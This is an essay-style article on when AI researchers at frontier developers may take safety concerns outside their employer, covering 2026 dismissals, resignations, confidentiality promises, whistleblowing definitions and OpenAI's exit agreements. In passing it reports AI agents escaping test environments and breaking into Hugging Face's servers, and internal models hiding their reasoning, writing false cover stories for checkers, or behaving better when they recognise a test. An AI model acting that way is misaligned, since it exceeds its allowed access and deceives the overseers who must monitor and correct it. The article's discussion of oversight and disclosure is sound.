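# When an AI Researcher Should Take a Safety Concern Outside Their Organization

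## Safety concerns inside AI companies

External escalation means telling someone outside an organization's reporting lines about a safety concern. In AI, this choice falls mostly to researchers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and at the independent bodies that test those models. Some of them come to believe that a model, or their employer's handling of it, endangers the public and that nobody inside will act. Researchers who speak outside may break a promise of confidentiality, lose their jobs, alarm people over an error, or give dangerous knowledge to people who would misuse it, but if they keep quiet, the public may stay exposed to a danger it has no other way of discovering. Engineers, doctors, lawyers and accountants have long faced versions of this problem, and their professions have written rules for it. AI researchers need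 no licence to practise and have fewer settled rules.

The question became pressing in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches, when the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Over a thousand staff of leading AI companies then signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of public posts. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. On September 29, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that executives had brushed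 aside two employees' warnings. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the three dispute. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could ever be safely released to the public.

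### What insiders know

AI developers use new models internally before releasing them, and they may never release some of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists facts about these models that developers should disclose but that no standard procedure requires them to report. These include the tasks the models perform, how long they run without human steering, what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the models fool their monitors. Safety staff know many of these facts from their daily work, and they see test results before anyone has decided which to publish. Some of the people who spoke to Mills described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the humans checking it. Outsiders could not discover this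 kind of behavior without access to the model.

Incidents are another part of the gap. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The article adds that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about further ones. Koch, Turner and Scorah are advocates who help AI whistleblowers, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also conceded that disclosure was slower than he would have liked.

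Arguments inside the company are the least visible to the public. Months before the break-in, the two OpenAI employees whose emails The New York Times saw were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later escaped their test environments. The emails show that staff had identified a weakness, and that management had answered them, long before the public could have known about it, but they do not prove that more monitoring would have prevented the escapes. OpenAI maintains that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

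There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get around them, and that news of a big internal advance could push competitors to hurry. Anthropic (2026) removes passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals, to protect intellectual property and avoid informing attackers. The complete text goes to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance.

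The same secrecy makes insiders valuable as sources. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that intellectual property law often keeps crucial information about AI systems secret, and whistleblowing has proved particularly effective where one side holds most of the facts, as in corporate wrongdoing. Whistleblowing here means that a current or former member of an organization discloses serious danger or wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. But companies divide sensitive information among teams for security, so a researcher who has seen an alarming result may not know that another team has built a safeguard against it.

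### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

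Most frameworks centre on thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protections. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises to filter what they will answer, control who may bypass the filters, continually try to break its own defences, and guard the models against theft.

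A developer can change the safety standard by which others judge it, openly and sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary and issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Since that February, it has separated the steps it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from more ambitious steps that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to alone. Staff may also learn of departures from the standard before anyone else does. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the resulting risk to be minimal, and outsiders learned of the lapses because it chose to publish them.

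A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. For most readers it is the only evidence of how the model performed against the thresholds, and the developer decides what to leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, in which the company promises to publish each model's relevant evaluations and risk classification while protecting commercial secrets and limiting information hazards, meaning risks from the spread of true information. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon would be such a hazard. A reader of the card cannot tell whether the developer withheld something to limit such a hazard or because the result was awkward.

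### What staff promise to keep secret

Employees of technology companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. The wording differs by employer, but these agreements commonly cover everything the company has not made public, including its models, training methods, product plans, and test results. The obligation normally continues after the employee leaves. Some employers also ask for a non-disparagement clause, typically in a severance agreement, which forbids criticism of the employer even when it reveals no secret. Internal policies on handling information add more detailed rules, and an employer can fire someone for breaking them without filing a lawsuit. NPR reported that OpenAI accused the three researchers of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information."

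Staff at external evaluators, independent bodies that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents, are in a similar position. They usually work by agreement with the developer and may have to sign their own non-disclosure agreements before seeing its confidential material.

### Who outside might receive a concern

Several kinds of bodies could take up a researcher's concern, and they differ in what they already know and what they can do about it.

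- External evaluators understand the technical evidence best. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, examined OpenAI's internal records on the Hugging Face break-in together with Redwood Research, another safety research organization. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses, as Charnock and colleagues relate. Evaluators cannot compel a company to do anything, and they depend on it for access.
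- Government AI institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both of them unreleased versions of safety filters to attack, and have used the results to strengthen the filters. The institutes test and advise; they do not license models.
- Regulators have legal powers, though so far narrow ones. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of models. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) proposes going further, with an office for AI that would receive and investigate tips as existing offices do for US financial regulators.
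- Legislators can hold hearings and change the law. Coxon testified before the New York City Council on October 5, according to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).
- The press reaches everyone, including people who should not have the information.

### Why concerns about AI are hard to judge

Many of the dangers that AI researchers fear break no law, unlike the falsified accounts or illegally dumped waste of familiar whistleblowing stories. It is generally legal for a company to train a model that nobody fully understands, use it internally, and then train a stronger one. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary; President Trump called it "morally binding". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports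 that in the same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Existing laws mostly require developers to assess risks and report on them. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internal models a developer should disclose, according to Charnock and colleagues. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might thus break the law by misdescribing a danger that it created legally. Pointing to a rule will therefore often not be enough, and a researcher will have to argue that the danger itself is serious.

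A second difficulty with that argument is that competent people disagree about how likely the dangers are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, says that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, but it also says, "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks." It adds that the testing of AI models still lacks a rigorous science. An engineer who doubts a bridge can calculate the load it will bear and compare the answer with an accepted standard, but tests of AI models have no equally settled basis.

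People inside AI companies disagree about the risks even though they are close to the evidence. Among the insiders who spoke to Mills, some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Companies also report difficulty judging the evidence in their own assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like". A manager who rejects a researcher's warning may therefore be hiding something or may simply read the same results differently, and the researcher may find it hard to tell which.

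### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case that combines these difficulties, a safety researcher at a frontier developer tests how much a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 3 of 10 runs, the model crosses the danger threshold that the company's safety framework sets for this ability. But according to the draft system card, the model did not reach the threshold. When the researcher objects, their manager replies that the runs were flawed. The company plans to release the model in two weeks.

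The manager could be right, because a fault in the set-up or scoring can produce a false alarm. If that happened in all three runs, the draft is correct. If the runs were sound, the statement in the card is false, and the seven other runs do little to change that. Anthropic found that some of its early tests lacked a technique called best-of-N, in which testers run the model several times and count its best answer, since a determined user can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one attempt in ten crosses it is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. A user who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one would gain less from repetition than this figure suggests.

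The framework might not settle the dispute either. Anthropic concedes in its own framework that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. A new set of evaluation runs, supervised by someone who reports to neither the researcher nor the manager, would help more than further argument between them. But the runs would take time, and the manager, who already considers the matter closed, has no obvious reason to request them before the release.

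## What counts as taking a concern outside

Only some of the researcher's options in this example would take the concern outside the company. To tell them apart, it helps to know who receives the concern, whether confidential material goes with it, and whether the employer authorized the contact.

Whether a step counts as external escalation depends on who receives the concern. A senior executive, the legal department, an ethics hotline and the board are all inside the organization, even if they are hard to reach. When engineers at BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, took worries about its automated trains to a board member in the early 1970s, they were still using an internal channel by this definition. An external evaluator, a regulator, a journalist or a friend at a rival company is outside, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

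Whether a researcher has taken a concern outside is separate from whether they have broken confidentiality. They could tell a journalist that they no longer trust how their employer tests for biological risks, without revealing any results. That might alarm people, but nobody could check it. Adding that 3 of 10 runs crossed the danger threshold would give an expert something to investigate, but it would also break the researcher's promise of secrecy unless the company had agreed to the disclosure.

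Whether the researcher had authorization is often the hardest part to establish. Some safety researchers speak to outsiders as part of their job, under a contract with an evaluator, on a manager's instructions, or because their team has always done so. Their permission to talk may not cover everything that comes up. For example, a researcher assigned to brief an evaluator about one incident may not have permission to mention test results for an unrelated model.

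Six common responses to the disputed biological-weapons test differ as follows.

| Response | What the researcher might do | Who receives the concern | Confidential material | Employer's authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | Ask the head of research to order new runs | Someone inside | Stays inside | Normally yes |
| Refusal to take part | Decline to approve the system card | Someone inside | Stays inside | Not required, but the employer may object |
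| Resignation with a public statement | Quit and post that the company's testing is unreliable | Everyone | Not necessarily any | No |
| Whistleblowing to an outsider | Send the test results to a regulator | Someone who may be able to act | Usually some | Usually no, though the law may protect the disclosure |
| Leaking | Post the test records online | Anyone outside | Yes, by definition | No, by definition |
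| Anonymous briefing | Describe the dispute to a reporter who agrees not to name them | The press, then everyone | Often some | Usually no |

These categories overlap. A researcher who sends the results to a regulator without permission is both blowing the whistle and leaking, because a leak is any unauthorized release of confidential information, whatever its purpose. An employer can therefore be right that someone leaked and still owe the public an answer about the danger. Refusing to take part, or quitting without explanation, does not count as external escalation, because nobody outside learns the reason.

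External escalation also includes conversations the employer has approved, such as when a researcher tells an outside evaluator about a worrying result. Most of the moral difficulty arises when the employer has not approved the conversation, though the researcher and the employer may later disagree about whether it did.

### Two definitions of whistleblowing

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli define whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organization of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to a person or body that may be able to do something about them. Later researchers have used this definition more than any other. The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola put more weight on the person's aim in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019). They define whistleblowing as a member of an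 organization with privileged access to information voluntarily reporting alleged wrongdoing there in order to start corrective action. Both definitions allow the report to go to someone inside the organization, so a report to the board can be whistleblowing without being external escalation.

The two definitions differ on motive. If a researcher reports a falsified system card to a regulator purely to hurt a manager they hate, the report meets all of Near and Miceli's conditions. But it falls outside Ceva and Bocchiola's definition, because the researcher is not trying to correct anything.

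The two definitions also differ over mistaken reports, at least on a literal reading. If a faulty set-up produced all three of the alarming runs in the biological-weapons test, then the draft card was accurate and there was no illegitimate practice to disclose. Near and Miceli's wording would exclude the researcher's report, whereas Ceva and Bocchiola require only an allegation. The difference matters in AI because the evidence is often in dispute when a researcher has to decide. A definition that depends on who later turns out to be right gives little help to someone who wants to know beforehand whether their report would count as whistleblowing.

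Neither definition fits legal dangers well. "Immoral" and "illegitimate" can cover lawful but reckless conduct, but a researcher may fear a danger that nobody caused through misconduct. Defining whistleblowing to include disclosing serious danger as well as wrongdoing solves this problem, but it also makes it easier for anyone with an alarming forecast to claim to be a whistleblower.

### The OpenAI dismissals

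*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around October 1, 2026, was the company's technical point of contact for METR. He and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

They gave different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

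Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. NPR reported that he took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and that he denied sharing any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow what the models are doing and why. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

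Wang's account involves no one outside OpenAI. She wrote that the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked. Koch and his co-authors add that, by her account, she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied being the source of a September 1 article in The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model, and wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had ever gone "outside the mandates of our jobs". They argued that abrupt dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. They urged the company to keep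 its models monitorable and to honor its promise to host independent auditors.

OpenAI answered the next day that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said an internal investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

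OpenAI did not say which information the three had mishandled, who had received it, or when. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. From that wording, it is unclear whether the company also objected to something Korbak told METR. METR declined to comment. Two weeks after the letter, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions. OpenAI may be withholding details for privacy or legal reasons, but outsiders cannot check the accusation without them.

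If the researchers' accounts are accurate, none of the three was dismissed for whistleblowing in the ordinary sense. Korbak and Balesni spoke to outsiders with what they understood to be the company's permission, so the dispute is about how far that permission went. Wang's case concerns access to information, and nothing in her account suggests that she passed any of it on. The clearest case of their taking a concern outside the company came afterwards, when they made their letter public.

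Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That reading assumes Korbak heard the real reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI disputes. The effect on colleagues depends less on who is right than on whether they know which conversation broke which rule. If they do not, they cannot tell which conversations are still safe, and a cautious person will say less to evaluators.

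Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, had an earlier dispute of this kind with the company. He said he had received an official warning after sending the board a memo about security. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that the incident just before his dismissal involved a document on safety and security measures that he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner called such sharing "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". The memo was internal dissent. Whether the document was a leak depends on what it contained and whether common practice amounted to permission. Korbak and Balesni disagree with OpenAI on the same two points.

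### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case is easier to classify because he addressed everyone at once and had already decided to leave. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In his posts, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans and can improve itself. He wrote that they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) also reports his warning that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

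The statements that Huamani quoted contain no test result, internal document or undisclosed incident. Coxon was judging the two companies' priorities, and readers could weigh his judgment knowing that he had worked at both and had given up his job. His posts did not contain enough information for them to check whether a particular model was dangerous.

This was a resignation with a public statement, and whether it was also whistleblowing is debatable. Coxon was a former member of both organizations, and his audience included lawmakers who could act. But Near and Miceli also require a disclosure, and an opinion about a well-known race between companies probably doesn't count as one, especially when AI companies have themselves warned of the dangers. His report of what colleagues believed is closer to a disclosure, since outsiders have few ways of learning that. Politicians have used the term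 "whistleblower" more loosely. The speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked Coxon to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Coxon's posts contained no secrets, but members of Congress responded to them. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and The News International reported that three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate were backing the same legislation. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that one House Democrat called for Congress to "act with urgency". Coxon gave his October 5 testimony to the city council, not Congress, while the council was considering a package of AI bills.

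Testifying to legislators is more likely to reveal confidential information than publishing a post. Someone writing a post can choose every word in advance and leave out anything secret, but a legislator can ask a witness what they saw, when, and in which model. A former employee who wants to keep a promise of confidentiality may have to decline the questions whose answers would be most useful.

Staff can also speak publicly without resigning. Huamani reported that two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon's posts in agreement. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Such statements tell outsiders about a concern, so they count as external escalation even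 if the employer does not mind. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell whether the employer approved a statement beforehand or merely tolerated it.

### The people who spoke to Axios

The New Voice of Ukraine describes the unnamed sources for Mills's November article in Axios as people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. That description could include former staff, contractors and others as well as current researchers. The sources described a split between researchers and executives over how fast AI should develop, and they worried that models could recognize a test and behave better during it.

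Some of this was already public, because in September the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had said under his own name that models were getting better at working out when humans were watching them. The anonymous sources went further by describing how unreleased models behaved. A typical confidentiality agreement would probably cover such descriptions, but an opinion that these models can never be released safely might reveal nothing confidential. Anonymity also doesn't prove that a source lacked permission, because companies sometimes let staff speak to reporters without being named. Some of these conversations were probably leaks, but others may not have been.

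Anonymity protects sources from retaliation and lets people speak who would otherwise stay silent. But readers lose much of what they need to judge the claims, such as which model a source worked with, whether the source saw the result or only heard about it, and whether the source had a grievance. The journalist may know these things but be unable to print them. Having many sources helps only if they learned what they know independently. Twenty people who heard about one alarming test at the same meeting can confirm that it was discussed there, but their accounts still describe a single test.

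Ceva and Bocchiola's definition is particularly hard to apply here because it depends on the sources' aims. Some may have wanted to force a change in policy, and others to influence an argument with colleagues. Near and Miceli's definition does not depend on motive, and press coverage can lead a regulator or legislator to act. To apply it, a reader would still need to know that a source was a current or former member of the company, and what practice they had disclosed.

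### Evaluators inside the company

Some AI companies have begun to let independent evaluators work inside them, which makes it harder to say who counts as an outsider. Koch and his co-authors report that in September, OpenAI's Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received such access, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

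OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI therefore continued its work with METR, which the three dismissed researchers had feared it might end. It is harder to judge from outside whether METR's access became narrower than it would otherwise have been.

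An embedded evaluator may see much of what an employee sees, but does not answer to the company's managers. Telling the evaluator about a safety concern therefore counts as taking it outside the organization, even if it feels like talking to a colleague. The evaluator may have been able to find most of the same information anyway. If the company's agreement with the evaluators allows staff to approach them on their own initiative, the employer has already authorized the contact.

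An embedded evaluator could be very useful to the researcher with the disputed biological-weapons test, because the evaluator would understand the evidence and could ask for new runs without depending on the researcher's manager. But if the agreement covered only how the company monitors its AI agents, the researcher would be passing confidential results to someone with no agreed role in biological testing, and could face an accusation much like the one Korbak describes. A company could remove most of this doubt by stating in writing that any employee may take any safety concern to its embedded evaluators, and by specifying what material employees may show them.

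The evaluators may face a similar choice. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic might find a serious danger, and the company might redact the key passage from the report. Publishing it anyway would not be whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's terms, because the researcher works for METR and Anthropic controls the dangerous practice. The researcher fits Ceva and Bocchiola's condition of privileged access well but does not clearly fit their condition of membership. In practice, the researcher would know as much as many employees and would have made a similar promise of secrecy.

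The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because government examiners can legally inspect a bank even if it objects. A private evaluator that publishes a redacted passage might warn the public of one danger but lose the access it needs to find others.

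## What a researcher owes the employer

A regulator might want to see the disputed biological-weapons results, but the researcher has promised the company to keep them secret. Employers who object to a disclosure usually begin with that promise. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The researcher promised to keep the company's confidential information secret.
2. People have a duty to keep their promises.
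3. Giving the test results to an outsider would break the promise.
4. Giving the results to an outsider is therefore wrong, unless something outweighs the duty.

The researcher's duty to the employer is what philosophers call pro tanto, meaning that it has weight but can be outweighed. Boot notes in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (2022) that people often treat whistleblowing as needing a justification, which suggests that they see it as a pro tanto wrong. People also tend to judge a source more harshly than the journalist who prints the story, perhaps because the source broke a promise that the journalist never made.

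Some people would allow no exception. In the 1990s Jeffrey Wigand, a former research chief at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, broke a confidentiality agreement to reveal what the company knew about nicotine. CFA Institute's *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report* (2013) describes a strict view on which Wigand's promises bound him unconditionally. Hardly anyone applies that standard to everyday promises. A person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may stop to help at a car crash, though they should apologize afterwards. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* calls this leftover obligation "moral residue" and says a justified whistleblower may have some too.

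The argument also applies only to what the researcher promised. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, for example, apparently broke no promise of confidentiality. But these agreements can be very broad. In its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) counted its "staffing", "practices" and "philosophies" as proprietary information, and barred former staff from disclosing any of it without written consent from the chief operating officer. Read literally, this would stop someone from telling a friend that their old team was understaffed. It is more reasonable to read such a promise as covering only what the employer has a legitimate interest in protecting, but a researcher who relies on that reading takes a legal risk.

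### Promises to hide a danger

The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that a promise to do something immoral is not binding. If it were, anyone could escape a moral obligation by promising someone else that they would violate it. He applied the same rule to promises not to act, which would include a promise to keep quiet about a danger.

Sidgwick pointed out, however, that a promise can sometimes make it right not to do what would otherwise be a duty. Someone who has promised all their spare money to a friend may no longer owe it to a hospital, even if the hospital would have put it to better use. Whether a promise of silence is binding therefore depends on how strict the duty to warn is. A researcher who could prevent many deaths with one phone call has a much stricter duty than one who could add a little to a public debate.

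Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argues that even a promise to do wrong can bind, so a person may have two real obligations and be able to meet only one. If Sidgwick is right, a researcher who promised to hide a serious danger has no obligation to keep that promise, but if Owens is right, they still owe the employer something and should disclose no more than the warning requires. Both views would allow a warning when the danger is grave and clear. In AI, it is often unclear whether a danger exists, and a researcher who assumes the promise has lapsed may later learn that there was no danger and the promise still held.

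Another objection is that the researcher and the company had no right to make this bargain, because the people at risk took no part in it. A builder and an engineer cannot agree between themselves that the tenants will do without a fire escape. Similarly, a confidentiality agreement cannot cancel whatever the researcher or the company already owes the public. This is a good reason to reject any contract that treats safety as the company's private business, and some statutes void secrecy clauses that would block reports to the authorities.

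Despite this objection, a company can keep some dangers secret without wronging the public. A bank that keeps quiet about a weak lock while it waits for a locksmith is protecting its customers. An AI company may likewise have good reason to hide a flaw in a safeguard until the flaw is fixed. The bargain becomes unfair when secrecy leaves people exposed to a danger that nobody is dealing with.

### Pressure and ignorance

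A promise may also not be binding because of how the employer obtained it. Chwang argues in *On Coerced Promises* that a coerced promise has no moral force because it gives the person who made it no new reason to keep it. Saprai (2019) describes this as the dominant view in *Promising Under Duress*, and discusses a partial exception proposed by Seana Shiffrin. She thinks a coerced promise can have some moral force if the victim came up with it, as when a hostage offers to pay for their release, but not if the captor dictated it.

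The agreement a researcher signs on joining a company does not look coerced. The company offers a well-paid job, and a researcher who refuses the terms is no worse off than before. Researchers do face some pressure, since other frontier developers ask for similar promises and someone whose visa depends on a job offer may feel unable to refuse. But if this kind of pressure were enough to void a promise, few employment contracts would be binding.

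A promise of secrecy is not void just because researchers make it before they know what secrets they will learn. A promise that covered only known facts would be nearly useless, and doctors also promise to keep their patients' secrets before hearing them. It would be different if the employer had deceived the recruit, for instance by describing its testing as honest when managers were already altering results.

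The case is harder when nobody lied but things turned out differently from what both sides expected. A safety researcher who joins a company with a published safety framework probably expects to keep bad test results confidential. They also expect the company to report accurately on whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the company stops doing so, the researcher can fairly say they never agreed to secrecy under those conditions. This argument holds only if the company really departed from what it published, and a disagreement over how to score a test may not count.

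### The OpenAI exit agreements

The argument from pressure is much stronger against the promises OpenAI used to require from departing staff. In the 2024 papers, OpenAI gave them 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Those who signed agreed not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take the equity back.

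The release allowed people to give information to government agencies, but this permission appeared in a paragraph that waived legal claims and any money an agency might recover on the employee's behalf. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects, according to *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (Purdy, 2019). It is unclear whether the waiver covered those rewards, but a cautious reader might have assumed it did.

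Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, refused to sign when he left in the spring of 2024. He explained in a LessWrong forum discussion started by simeon_c that he wanted to remain free to criticize the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He estimated that the equity he gave up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets put the amount at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Kokotajlo also pointed out that the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

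On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox that former employees could not even acknowledge that their non-disclosure agreement existed, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even if people refused to sign. He apologized for the provision and said he had not known about it. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents containing such provisions, which Altman and two other executives had reportedly signed. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures do not prove that Altman knew about the provision.

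OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already agreed to it, unless the promise was mutual. It also wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the papers. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them.

These agreements come close to coercion because OpenAI was threatening to take away something people already had. The company also wrote the terms, so Shiffrin's exception for promises the victim proposed would not apply. OpenAI could answer that staff had accepted their equity on the condition that they sign a release when they left. But in its exit letter, OpenAI called this document a "release of claims", which sounds like a promise not to sue. An employee who had agreed in advance to sign one could reasonably be surprised to find a lifelong ban on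 criticism in it.

Keeping the non-disparagement agreements secret did further harm. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had signed OpenAI non-disclosure agreements at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and saw nothing wrong with them, but thought secret non-disparagement agreements were much worse because other people might take a signer's silence as a good sign. If hundreds of former employees cannot criticize a company or explain why they can't, outsiders may conclude that they left satisfied.

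In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who shared confidential information about risks.

Anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the SEC about the agreements, which they described as recent in a letter dated July 1 (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). They alleged that OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from warning regulators, and asked for an immediate investigation of its "prior NDAs" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). On August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024)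 asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its contracts and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action.

Since then, several companies have changed their rules on criticism. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and recognizes the right to report to government agencies, though AIWI warns that the protection may be voluntary and the process may not be independent of executives. In a January 2026 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that agreements restricting criticism cannot block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI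 and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. AIWI also cites California's SB 53, which now protects some AI whistleblowers, and a federal bill introduced in 2025 that had not passed by mid-2026.

The confidentiality promises that staff make when they join have changed much less. The dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, for instance, was about sensitive information rather than disparagement.

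### Loyalty

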